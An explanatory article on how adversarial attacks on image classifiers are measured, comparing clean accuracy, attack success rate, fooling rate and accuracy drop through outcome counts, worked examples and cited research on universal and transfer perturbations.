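# Clean accuracy, attack success rate and fooling rate as measures of adversarial attacks on image classifiers

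## What is being measured when an image classifier is attacked?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dog", "wolf" or "pier". Most current classifiers are neural networks. A carefully chosen change to the picture, often too small for a person to notice, can make such a network return a different label. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and producing one is an adversarial attack. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces modern research on these attacks to 2013, when two groups independently found effective ways to compute adversarial examples.

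Researchers usually report the outcome of an attack in percentages, and three are common. Clean accuracy is how often the classifier is right on unaltered images, the attack success rate is how often the attack achieves its aim, and the fooling rate is how often the attack changes the classifier's label. These measures can have very different values in the same experiment. Understanding why requires knowing what a classifier returns, how an attacker may alter an image, and what counts as success.

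### Images, labels and predictions

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A grey-scale picture of h by w pixels has h × w numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A colour picture has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, has 150,528. Image files typically store each number as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers often divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1.

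The classifier can be written as a function f that takes the list of pixel values x and returns f(x), one of C possible labels. C is 10 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures that many experiments use, and 1,000 for ImageNet-1k, the standard large collection. In the usual design, described in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), the network computes a score for every label, converts the scores into C numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and returns the label with the largest number. The returned label doesn't show how close the second-largest number was. To change the label, an attacker only has to make another label's number the largest.

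Researchers evaluate a classifier on a test set, a collection of labeled images held back from training. The label attached to each image x is its true label, y. The label that the classifier gives to the unmodified image, f(x), is the clean prediction, whether it is right or wrong. Clean accuracy is the share of test images for which f(x) = y.

The "true" label y is not always correct. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-examined the validation images of ImageNet-1k, on which most papers report their results. They found that about 12% of the original labels are incorrect, that 33.3% of the images have several valid labels, and that 3.8% show no object from any of the 1,000 classes. Part of the problem is that the dataset gives each image only one label, which typically came from the search query that retrieved the image. Under the new labels, the accuracy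 of ordinary supervised models rose by only up to 1.2%, but a wrong label can decide how a single image is scored. One photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge, so a classifier that returns "suspension bridge" for it counts as wrong. Such errors can affect any statistic that uses y, but not one that only compares two predictions of the same classifier.

### The perturbation and its budget

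The attacker adds a second list of numbers, the adversarial perturbation δ, to the pixel values x, so the classifier receives x + δ. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes such perturbations as small but deliberately worst-case, and offers an explanation of why a small perturbation is enough. The simplest possible classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. The attacker shifts every pixel value by the same small amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. With n pixel values and weights of average size m, the sum grows by ε × m × n. Each shift is tiny, but there may be 150,528 of them, and they all increase the sum. Random noise of the same size changes the sum far less, because its effects mostly cancel out.

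Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that deep networks, though not linear sums, behave enough like them for the same trick to work. They replaced the weights with the gradient, which gives the direction to shift each pixel value to raise the network's error. Their "fast gradient sign method" takes a single step along the signs of the gradient. On handwritten digits, with shifts of a quarter of the full brightness range, it made one kind of network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, whereas that kind of network misclassified about 1% of unaltered images. Many later attacks take a series of smaller steps and recompute the gradient each time.

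An attack is only meaningful if the change to the image is limited, since an attacker could otherwise replace the picture of a dog with a picture of a fox. This limit is called the perturbation budget. The most common measure of the size of δ is the maximum-change norm, ‖δ‖∞, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. Requiring ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε allows any number of pixels to change, each by up to ε.

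A typical value is ε = 10/255, or 10 grey levels out of 255. Under that budget, a pixel value of 120 may end up anywhere from 110 to 130. A value of 250 may fall to 240 but can rise only to 255, the top of the scale. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, call 10/255 a popular choice in their field, but it is only a convention. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), for instance, reports attacks at both 4/255 and 16/255. The larger budget permits every perturbation that the smaller one permits and many more, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the budget.

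Other norms count the pixels that change or take the Euclidean length of δ, and sizes measured in different norms are not directly comparable. All norms are proxies for whether the picture still looks the same, and Carlini and Wagner concede that none measures this perfectly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls attacks within such budgets a "highly limited" model of real-world threats. It keeps the budgets because a precise rule makes results comparable and because a classifier that fails under this rule will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

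### What the attacker wants and what the attacker has

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label t in advance and succeeds only if f(x + δ) = t. With 1,000 classes, 999 labels count as success for an untargeted attack and only one for a targeted attack, so targeted attacks are normally harder.

The difficulty of a targeted attack also depends on the target label t. Getting a classifier to label a dog as a wolf is presumably easier than getting it to label the dog as a pier. Carlini and Wagner therefore ran their targeted attacks with three choices of wrong label: one drawn at random, the easiest to reach, and the hardest to reach. They also point out that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, the easiest attack requires no change to the image in 20% of cases, because the classifier already returns a wrong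 label. These cases matter a good deal when interpreting attack success rates.

Some attacks, such as the fast gradient sign method, compute a new δ for each image. A universal perturbation is a single δ that the attacker adds to every image, including images not used to compute it. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed that such perturbations exist for large image classifiers. Their algorithm starts from a perturbation of zero and goes through a set of images. Whenever an image with the current perturbation still gets its original label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra perturbation that changes the label, adds it to the current one, and brings the result back within the budget. It repeats this over the set until the share of changed labels exceeds a chosen threshold. The researchers computed perturbations on 10,000 training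 images with a budget of 10 grey levels and tested them on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Depending on the network, between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels changed.

That procedure doesn't use true labels. The algorithm only checks whether the prediction changes when the perturbation is added, and the fooling rates in the paper count the same thing. An image that the network already misclassified without the perturbation can therefore count towards the total.

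A further difference concerns which model the attacker works on. Computing a gradient takes access to the inside of the network. NIST speaks of a white-box attack when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and of a black-box attack when the attacker has little or none, though perhaps the chance to submit pictures and see what comes back. A transfer attack manages without even that. The attacker computes the perturbation on a different network, the surrogate, and then uses it against the real one. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) states the condition strictly: no access to the attacked model's parameters or gradients, and not a single query to it while computing the perturbation. (That paper calls the attacked model the "target model", which has nothing to do with targeted attacks. "Victim model" is the less confusing name.)

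Attacks transfer between networks because different networks often err on the same altered picture, but their success varies widely. For a benchmark in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) used a many-step version of the fast gradient sign method to compute perturbations on ResNet-50 for 1,000 ImageNet-style images, with a budget of 16/255. The same altered pictures succeeded 99.6% of the time on ResNet-50 itself, 36.5% on VGG-16 and 7.5% on a vision transformer. An attack success rate is therefore incomplete without the names of both the network used to compute the perturbation and the network on which it was tested.

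### Encoders and downstream tasks

Many classifiers now have two parts, often from different makers. The first is a pre-trained encoder, a large network that turns a picture into a feature vector, which is a list of numbers summarising what the picture shows. A current example is Meta's DINOv3, described in *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025). It was trained on images without human labels, and one fixed copy can serve many uses without further training. The second part is a classifier that a user trains on the feature vectors for their own task, such as telling traffic signs apart, which is called the downstream task. If g is the encoder and h the user's classifier, the prediction is f(x) = h(g(x)). *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker who can obtain g but does not know the downstream task. Because g returns no label, the attacker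 cannot aim for a wrong one, so the attack pushes the altered picture's feature vector as far as it can from the original's. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead steers the features towards those of a chosen second picture, so that h will give both pictures the same label, whatever that label is. In both attacks, the shift in features can change a label only once someone attaches an h, and the outcome can differ between downstream tasks.

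### One dog, several verdicts

After an attack, each test image has three labels: the true label y, the clean prediction f(x) and the attacked prediction f(x + δ). A targeted attack adds a fourth, the attacker's target label t. To get a percentage, the researcher compares the attacked prediction with one of the other labels, counts the images that meet the condition, and divides by some total.

Suppose a test image has the true label "dog". The classifier returns "wolf" for the original image and "fox" for the attacked version.

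The attack on this image does not lower the classifier's accuracy, because the prediction differs from the true label both before and after the attack. The attack succeeds if the measure is whether the clean prediction changed, since "wolf" became "fox". If the measure is whether the classifier predicts the attacker's target, the attack succeeds if the target was "fox" and fails if it was "cat".

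The choice of denominator matters just as much. *Shared Vulnerabilities* normally uses 500 images that every model in the comparison classified correctly before the attack, which would exclude the dog. *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) divides the number of changed predictions by the size of the whole test set, so the dog would be included and would count as fooled. A researcher who counts every wrong answer under attack, over all images, would count the dog as a successful attack even if its label had stayed "wolf".

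Carlini and colleagues note in a footnote that papers often count an attack as successful only if the classifier got the original image right, but some accept any change of prediction. The two rules give almost the same result for a classifier that is nearly always right, because it misclassifies few of the original images. Many classifiers are much less accurate than that. To interpret a reported success rate, readers therefore need to know which label the researchers compared the attacked prediction with, which images they divided by, and how much other choices could have changed the figure.

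## What do clean accuracy, attack success rate and fooling rate each count?

These measures all add up the same test results in different ways. The classifier labels every test image before and after the attack. Each label is right or wrong, and an image labeled incorrectly both times may keep the same wrong label or get a different one, so there are five possible outcomes. In the table below, a letter stands for the number of images with each outcome, and the last column gives invented counts for a test set of 1,000 images.

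| Count | Before the attack | After the attack | A picture of a dog | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | right | right | "dog", then "dog" | 280 |
| b | right | wrong | "dog", then "fox" | 420 |
| c | wrong | right | "wolf", then "dog" | 30 |
| d | wrong | the same wrong label | "wolf", then "wolf" | 90 |
| e | wrong | a different wrong label | "wolf", then "fox" | 180 |

Every image falls into exactly one row, so the test set has N = a + b + c + d + e images. Two rows cover the images classified correctly before the attack, whose label either stays the same or becomes wrong. The other three cover the images misclassified before the attack, whose label can stay the same, become correct or change to another wrong label.

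Attacks sometimes correct a classifier's mistakes (row c), though attackers don't intend this. It happens especially when the attack doesn't use the true label. In *MiniFool*, Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025) tried an attack developed for particle-physics data on handwritten digits, using a network that reads more than 98% of them correctly. The network misread one 9 as an 8, with a score of almost 99%. The attack lowered the score for "8" without aiming at any other digit, and the network then returned "9" with a score of 83%. About 80% of the digits that the network had misread ended up with their correct label. This share is probably so high because there are only ten digits and the true one is often the network's second choice. With 1,000 labels, there are many more wrong labels an image could end up with. In the invented example, the attack corrects 30 of the 300 initially wrong images,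 or 10%.

The five counts depend only on the label that the classifier returns. An attack may lower the classifier's confidence in a label without changing the label, and the image then stays in row a or d. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, call such a perturbation a "pseudo-attack" if it raises the network's loss (the error score that training tries to reduce) but leaves the top label unchanged. Every measure in this section counts a pseudo-attack the same way as an attack that had no effect.

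### From counts to percentages

Each measure is a fraction, or a difference between fractions, of these counts.

| Measure | In words | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | share of all images with a right label before the attack | (a + b)/N | 70% |
| Accuracy under attack | share of all images with a right label after the attack | (a + c)/N | 31% |
| Accuracy drop | clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack | (b − c)/N | 39 points |
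| Relative accuracy drop | accuracy drop divided by clean accuracy | (b − c)/(a + b) | 55.7% |
| Attack success rate | share of initially right images that the attack makes wrong | b/(a + b) | 60% |
| Fooling rate | share of all images whose label changes | (b + c + e)/N | 63% |
| Error under attack | share of all images with a wrong label after the attack | (b + d + e)/N | 69% |

Any of the last five rows could be used to measure how well the attack worked, and their values range from 39 to 69. The names of these measures also vary between papers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* defines "attack success rate" as error under attack, and *SAIPAS* (2025), which covers attacks on radar image recognition, defines "fooling rate" as b/(a + b).

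An attack that does nothing (δ = 0) leaves every label unchanged, so b, c and e are all zero. The accuracy drop, the attack success rate and the fooling rate are then zero too. Error under attack would still be 30%, because the classifier was already wrong on 300 images. Subtracting those 30 points from the 69% error under attack in the example gives the accuracy drop of 39 points.

The fooling rate and error under attack are only six points apart in the example, but they count different images. Both include the 420 images that went from right to wrong and the 180 that went from one wrong label to another. The fooling rate also includes the 30 recoveries, which went from wrong to right, while error under attack includes the 90 images that kept the same wrong label. If c and d were equal, the two percentages would be identical but would still cover different images. Recoveries and changes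 from wrong to wrong explain why the fooling rate is 24 points higher than the accuracy drop.

The attack success rate excludes the 300 images that the classifier got wrong before the attack. Of the 700 images it had classified correctly, the attack made it misclassify 420, so the rate is 420/700, or 60%. Dividing 420 by all 1,000 test images would give 42%.

The relative accuracy drop has the same denominator, 700, yet it comes to 55.7% and not 60%. The difference is the 30 recoveries, which raise accuracy under attack and so make the drop smaller. Some researchers avoid this by attacking only the images that the classifier gets right. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, do so, and their "adversarial accuracy" is therefore a/N, which would be 28% in the example. With that definition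 a simple equation holds:

adversarial accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

In the example, 70% × 40% = 28%. Wei and colleagues also count only images that were classified correctly before the attack in the numerator of their adversarial accuracy. Putting the table's 31% into the same equation gives an attack success rate of 55.7% instead of the correct 60%. To work out a success rate from two published accuracies, a reader has to know whether the second includes recoveries.

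Images that the classifier mislabels before any attack are left out because researchers often want to know how it would do against the strongest attacker that the budget permits. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) defines robust accuracy as the share of test images for which no perturbation within the budget leads to a wrong label. An image that starts out wrong cannot belong to that share, because the attacker can leave it unchanged. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) accordingly counts a change of zero as an adversarial perturbation for such an image.

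Researchers can't try every perturbation, so they run several strong attacks and count an image as robustly classified if all of them fail. The resulting figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might fool the classifier on some of those images. For the same reason, a measured attack success rate is a lower bound on what the strongest attacker could achieve.

A universal perturbation, by contrast, is added to every image, including those the classifier already gets wrong, so it is normal for some of these to become correctly classified. The fooling rate comes from work on universal perturbations.

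### The origin of the fooling rate

When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced universal perturbations, they stated the attacker's goal as two conditions. One is the budget. The other, in the notation used so far, is

P( f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) ) ≥ τ

where P is the probability for a randomly chosen natural image x, and τ is the fooling rate that the attacker wants to reach. (The paper itself has v for the perturbation and writes the threshold as 1 − δ, so its δ is a number and not a list of pixel changes.) For a finite set of m images, the probability becomes a simple average:

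fooling rate = (1/m) × Σ 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) ≠ f(xᵢ) ]

The bracket equals 1 if the label of image i changes and 0 if it doesn't. In terms of the outcome counts, the fooling rate is (b + c + e)/N.

The formula first appears in the paper as the algorithm's stopping rule. The researchers later compute the same quantity on new images and report it as a result.

The main experiment, with a budget of 10 grey levels, covered six networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues don't give the networks' clean accuracy, but public versions of all six are available with the software library MatConvNet, whose *Pretrained models* lists these versions' error rates on the ImageNet validation set. The right-hand column below gives clean accuracy as 100% minus that error rate.

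| Network | Fooling rate | Clean accuracy of the public version |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 58.9% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 57.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 77.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 65.8% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 71.5% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 71.3% |

The accuracies are approximate, because they vary slightly with how the images are resized and cropped, and MatConvNet describes its copy of GoogLeNet as a little worse than expected. They are still close enough for rough calculations. VGG-F gets about 41.1% of the images wrong without any attack. Even if the perturbation changed the labels of all of these, the other 52.6% of the test set whose labels changed must have gone from right to wrong. That is at least 89% of the images that VGG-F initially classified correctly, so the attack was very effective on this network by any measure. For VGG-19, the same calculation gives an attack success rate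 between 69% and 100%. The published fooling rate of 77.8% can't narrow that range, because it doesn't separate b from c and e.

The researchers also compared a universal perturbation on CaffeNet with a random one of the same Euclidean length, about a twenty-fifth of the length of a typical image. The universal perturbation changed 85% of the labels and the random one changed 10%. A fooling rate of a few per cent is therefore weak evidence that an attack is effective, because some images are so close to the border between two labels that almost any disturbance changes their label.

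Later algorithms reach higher fooling rates than these. SPGD, from *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025), has a fooling rate of 92.9% on VGG-19 and 90.3% on ResNet-152. The measure itself has hardly changed. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: A Survey* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) defines it in the same way. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) calls it "widely used in universal attacks" and reports it on the same validation set, with the same budget, for perturbations that attackers compute without real images.

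### Misclassification without a true label

The fooling rate counts how often the perturbation changes the network's prediction. Its formula doesn't include the true label y, yet Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues write in their abstract that the perturbation "causes natural images to be misclassified with high probability". A changed prediction and a misclassification are equivalent only for images that the network initially classifies correctly. Going by the public versions of the networks, the other images made up between 23% and 43% of the test set. If a network mistakes a dog for a wolf and the perturbation changes its prediction to "dog", the attack counts as a success even though the prediction is now correct. If the prediction stays "wolf", the attack counts as a failure even though the network has misclassified the picture both times.

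The paper's other terms have the same ambiguity. Its pseudocode uses "desired accuracy on perturbed samples" for the share of labels that the attacker allows to stay unchanged. Accuracy here means agreement with the clean prediction, so a network whose predictions all stayed the same under attack would score 100%, even if some of them were wrong.

The choice makes sense because the researchers were studying decision boundaries, the borders in the space of all possible images where a network's predicted label changes. An image's true label has no bearing on whether it has crossed a boundary. A measure without true labels also works on unlabelled pictures, and the researchers show their perturbation working on photographs from a mobile phone. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) recommends counting changed predictions when the evaluator has no true labels,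 though it uses the name "misclassification rate".

How much the missing label matters depends on how common recoveries and wrong-to-wrong changes are. A side result in the paper suggests that universal perturbations produce few recoveries. For GoogLeNet, the researchers drew a graph with an arrow from each label to the label that most of its images receive under the perturbation. Most arrows led to a handful of "dominant labels". An initially misclassified image recovers only if the perturbation changes its label to the true one, which should be rare when most images end up with the same few labels. Most initially misclassified images whose label changes would then fall into row e.

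### Three definitions of a successful attack

The fooling rate and error under attack correspond to two different ideas of what an adversarial example is. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in the literature by asking what the attacked prediction is supposed to differ from. They allow for the possibility that the perturbation alters what the picture really shows. So let y(x) be the true label of the original image and y(x + δ) the true label of the altered one. An attack then succeeds under

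- prediction change if f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), meaning that the classifier gives a new answer;
- corrupted instance if f(x + δ) ≠ y(x), meaning that the classifier fails to name what the original showed;
- error region if f(x + δ) ≠ y(x + δ), meaning that the classifier is wrong about the picture it actually received.

The fooling rate is the share of images for which the attack changes the model's prediction (the "prediction change" definition of success), which is 63% in the example. Error under attack is the share for which the prediction after the attack differs from the original image's correct label (the "corrupted instance" definition), which is 69%. The attack success rate uses only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, and for these the two definitions are equivalent.

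The match is not quite exact, because Diochnos and colleagues count an image as vulnerable if any altered version within the budget meets the condition, while an experiment tests only the perturbations the attack found. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, restates the definitions for one given perturbation, which fits the measured rates directly. Liu's prediction-change robustness is 100% minus the fooling rate, or 37% in the example, and "corrupted-instance robustness accuracy" is accuracy under attack, or 31%. Liu adds that mixing up these definitions can lead to claims that only appear to contradict each other.

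All three definitions agree under two assumptions. The first, initial correctness, is that the clean prediction is right, so f(x) = y(x). The prediction then changes exactly when it no longer matches the original image's label, so prediction change coincides with corrupted instance. Initial correctness also makes the outcome counts c, d and e zero, so the fooling rate, the attack success rate, error under attack and the accuracy drop all equal b/N.

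The second assumption, which Diochnos and colleagues call truth proximity, is that a small change leaves the true label as it was, so y(x + δ) = y(x). Under this assumption, the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions coincide. The prediction-change definition is still guaranteed to agree with them only when the clean prediction was right.

Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because it is the only one of the three that guarantees a misclassification. They consider a perfect classifier. Suppose an attacker with a large perturbation budget alters a picture of a dog until it really is a picture of a fox. A perfect classifier answers "dog" for the original and "fox" for the new picture, and is right both times. Under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, this still counts as a successful attack. No attack on a perfect classifier can succeed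 under the error-region definition, which seems more sensible.

The definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction, as the same authors prove for a simple learning problem. Each input is a string of random bits, and its true label is 1 if certain bits are all 1, and otherwise 0. The classifier applies a rule of the same form but may check the wrong bits. Robustness is the average number of bits an attacker has to flip to succeed. Under prediction change, it is almost exactly half the number of bits the classifier checks. Under the error-region definition, it is at most one more than the number of bits checked by the shorter of the two rules.

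Suppose a classifier returns 1 only when 100 bits are all 1, while the true rule checks only 4 bits. The classifier returns 0 for practically every string. Changing that answer takes about 50 flips, since about half of the 100 bits are already 1. The classifier is therefore very robust to attacks that change its answer, but an attacker can also make it wrong by changing the true label. This means setting the 4 bits of the true rule to 1 while the classifier still returns 0, which takes 5 flips in the worst case. The equivalent for images would be a dog that the attacker has turned into a fox but the classifier still calls a dog. Neither the fooling rate nor error under attack would count it.

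The drawback of the error-region definition is that someone has to know the true label of the altered input. Liu finds this inconvenient and uses the corrupted-instance definition instead. Diochnos and colleagues accept that researchers may have to use the other two definitions as approximations, but want to keep the definition of an attack separate from the method of estimating it.

How good the approximation is depends on the two assumptions. Truth proximity is usually the safer one for image classifiers, because the budget is kept small so that a dog still looks like a dog. Where it fails, the usual count may be too high. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) separates "consistent" perturbations, which preserve the true label, from those that change it. The standard robust error includes both, so it is an upper bound on the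 error that label-preserving attacks can cause.

The assumption that the classifier is correct before the attack fails much more often. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe the three definitions as nearly equivalent in practice, but they are considering classifiers with high accuracy. The classifier in the example is wrong on 300 of 1,000 images before the attack, and the public versions of CaffeNet and VGG-F are wrong even more often. If the perturbation is small, error under attack is still a fair estimate of how often an attacked image ends up in the error region for such a classifier. The fooling rate is a poor estimate because it counts a change from a wrong label to the right one as a success for the attacker, and an unchanged wrong label as a failure.

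## Why can the fooling rate exceed the accuracy drop?

In the example of 1,000 images, the attack changes 63% of the labels but costs the classifier only 39 points of accuracy. The outcome counts account for the other 24 points. The fooling rate is (b + c + e)/N and the accuracy drop is (b − c)/N, so

fooling rate − accuracy drop = [(b + c + e) − (b − c)]/N = (2c + e)/N

The 420 images that go from right to wrong (b) add the same amount to the fooling rate and the accuracy drop, so they don't affect the gap between them. The gap comes from the 180 images that swap one wrong label for another (e), which add only to the fooling rate, and the 30 recoveries (c), which count twice because they raise the fooling rate and reduce the accuracy drop. The gap is therefore (2 × 30 + 180)/1,000 = 0.24, or 24 percentage points, which matches the difference between 63% and 39%.

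Changing one wrong label to another adds one image to the fooling rate without changing accuracy. Changing a wrong label to the correct one widens the gap between the fooling rate and the accuracy drop by two images, because it adds one to the fooling rate and subtracts one from the accuracy drop.

Neither c nor e can be negative, so the fooling rate is never smaller than the accuracy drop if both come from the same predictions. The two are equal only if every initially misclassified image keeps its wrong label (c = e = 0).

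With only two classes, e is always zero, because a misclassified image whose label changes must get the right one. The gap is then 2c/N, so the share of images that recovered is half the gap. If a two-class classifier has a fooling rate of 50% and an accuracy drop of 30 points, 10% of the images recovered and 40% went from right to wrong.

With more classes this no longer works. In the example, the 24-point gap could come from 120 recoveries, from 240 wrong-to-wrong changes, or from a mix of the two. The number of images that went from right to wrong could be anywhere from 390 to 510. The clean accuracy, accuracy drop and fooling rate together therefore only narrow the attack success rate to between 55.7% and 72.9%.

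### Bounds on the accuracy drop

Some papers, such as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' work on universal perturbations, give a fooling rate but no accuracy under attack. If the clean accuracy is available from elsewhere, readers can still work out upper and lower bounds on the accuracy drop. Let A be the clean accuracy and F the fooling rate, both as fractions of the test set.

The accuracy drop is largest when the attack changes the predicted labels of as many initially correct images as possible and corrects no initially misclassified ones. Only a share A of the images is initially correct, so the drop can't exceed the fooling rate F or the clean accuracy A.

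The drop is smallest if as many changes as possible are recoveries. The initially wrong images make up a share 1 − A. If F is no larger than that, every change could be a recovery, and accuracy would then rise by F. If F is larger, at most 1 − A of the changes can be recoveries, and the remaining F − (1 − A) must go from right to wrong. Subtracting the recoveries from these gives F − 2(1 − A). In short:

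- the drop is at most the smaller of F and A;
- the drop is at least F − 2(1 − A) if F is larger than 1 − A;
- otherwise, the drop is at least −F.

With a clean accuracy of A = 0.70 and a fooling rate of F = 0.63, the accuracy drop could be anywhere from 3 to 63 points. The actual drop is 39 points, but a reader couldn't work that out from the two published numbers alone.

A fooling rate proves a loss of accuracy only if it is more than twice the clean error rate. Similar fooling rates can therefore imply different ranges of accuracy loss for different networks. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues added a universal perturbation computed on VGG-19 to the images given to other networks, it changed 57.2% of CaffeNet's predicted labels and 58.0% of ResNet-152's. The public versions of these networks have clean accuracies of 57.4% and 77.0%. With those values, ResNet-152 must have lost between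 12 and 58 points of accuracy, while CaffeNet could have gained up to 28 points or lost up to 57.

Even a very high fooling rate doesn't determine the accuracy drop. The perturbation computed on VGG-F changed 93.7% of that network's predicted labels, but the drop couldn't exceed the network's clean accuracy of 58.9%. It could be anywhere between 11.5 and 58.9 points.

The lower bounds correspond to a very unfavorable case for the attack. CaffeNet would gain 28 points only if the perturbation corrected every mistake the network makes. Narrowing the range requires some knowledge of how the perturbation affects misclassified images.

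### The fooling rate as a weighted average

The fooling rate mixes two groups of images. Among the initially correct ones, the share whose label changes is the attack success rate, S. Let W be the corresponding share among the initially wrong ones, (c + e)/(c + d + e). Weighting each share by the size of its group gives

F = A × S + (1 − A) × W

In the example, W is 210/300, or 70%, and 0.70 × 60% + 0.30 × 70% = 63%.

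The fooling rate is a weighted average of the rates at which initially correct and initially wrong images change label, so it lies between the two. It is therefore higher than the attack success rate if initially wrong images change label more often than initially correct ones, and lower if they change less often. The table below adds two invented attacks on the same classifier. All three attacks cause the classifier to mislabel the same 420 of the 700 initially correct images, and they differ only in their effect on the 300 initially wrong images.

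| | Recoveries (c) | Same wrong label (d) | New wrong label (e) | Attack success rate | Fooling rate | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30 | 90 | 180 | 60% | 63% | 39 points |
| Few wrong labels change | 10 | 210 | 80 | 60% | 51% | 41 points |
| No wrong labels change | 0 | 300 | 0 | 60% | 42% | 42 points |

As the fooling rate falls from 63% to 42%, the accuracy drop rises slightly. Ranking these attacks by fooling rate would therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by accuracy drop, and they would tie on attack success rate.

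### Do misclassified images change label more easily?

W is plausibly larger than S because a classifier often gets an image wrong when two labels are nearly tied, and an attack can then easily change the prediction. Several experiments support this, though mostly with small images.

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, used an attack called DeepFool to estimate how far images are from the nearest decision boundary. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest boundary of that linear approximation, and repeats this until the network's label for the image changes. The length of the total change approximates the distance. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, misclassified images were significantly closer to a boundary than correctly classified ones, both for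 a normally trained network and for one whose training included attacked images.

Mickisch and colleagues suggest that training may cause this. Training penalises wrong answers, so it moves the boundary towards misclassified images and leaves some of them close to it but still on the wrong side. The evidence is limited. They describe the paper as work in progress, the images are simple, and DeepFool may overestimate the distance to the boundary because it doesn't always find the shortest way across.

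Misclassified images may also be harder. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) uses computer-generated pictures of curves, and the classifier has to decide whether a curve crosses itself. Many of the misclassified pictures showed crossings that are hard to spot. About 53% of the misclassified pictures were very close to the border between the true classes, compared with 6% of regular ones. This border is different from the classifier's own, but the two should be close together in most places if the classifier is accurate.

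A more direct test is to change images slightly and count the labels that change. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, applied six mild changes to each image: a two-degree rotation, a little more brightness, a little more contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. They then measured how well the share of unchanged labels separates correct from incorrect predictions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average for four networks on four datasets was 0.70. Misclassified images changed label more often than correctly classified ones, but the two groups overlapped considerably.

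The same paper explains why misclassified images change label more often. An image's margin is the highest-scoring label's lead over the runner-up. For the label to change, a rival's score has to gain at least that much on the leader's. The gain can't exceed √2 times the Euclidean length of the change in all the scores. An image can therefore change label either because its margin is small or because its scores move a lot. Kalita and Singh compared correct and incorrect predictions with similar margins and found that their scores moved by about the same amount (0.515 on the scale above). So misclassified images change label more often mostly because their margins are smaller, not because their scores move more.

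The predicted labels of correctly classified images change too, sometimes in large numbers. JPEG compression changed 21.7% of the predicted labels on CIFAR-10. These networks misclassify only about 14% of the images in that dataset, so at least about 8% of all images must have gone from right to wrong.

Wrong predictions are not always easier to change than right ones. Among predictions that the network scored at 90% or higher, wrong ones changed about as often as right ones. On OCTMNIST, a collection of retinal scans with four classes, one network had an accuracy of 62.9%, and the six changes altered only 8.7% of its labels on average. Even if every altered label had been wrong to begin with, fewer than a quarter of the wrong labels would have changed. Leaving out the rotation, which had no effect on these tiny images, raises this limit only to 28%. Part of the reason is that some diseases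 were rare in the training data. Scans showing drusen, deposits under the retina, made up 8% of the training images, and the network recognised only 12% of those in the test set. Its wrong answers for the rest were as stable as its other answers.

All six of these changes are harmless, but in a real attack, W also depends on the attack's aim. Attacks that use the true label are usually designed to raise the network's error. For an image that the network already misclassifies, such an attack can do this by making the network more confident in the wrong label, which leaves the label unchanged. The algorithm for universal perturbations is instead designed to change every clean prediction, including the wrong ones. W is therefore likely to be higher for universal perturbations, at least on the network for which the attacker computed them. When an attack changes nearly every label, S and W are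 both close to 100%, so the difference between them hardly matters.

### Collapse onto a few labels

Some attacks make a classifier return the same label, or one of a few labels, for almost every image. If it returns one label for every image, it is right only on images of that class, so its accuracy under attack equals that class's share of the test set. This is 10% with ten equally common classes and 0.1% with 1,000.

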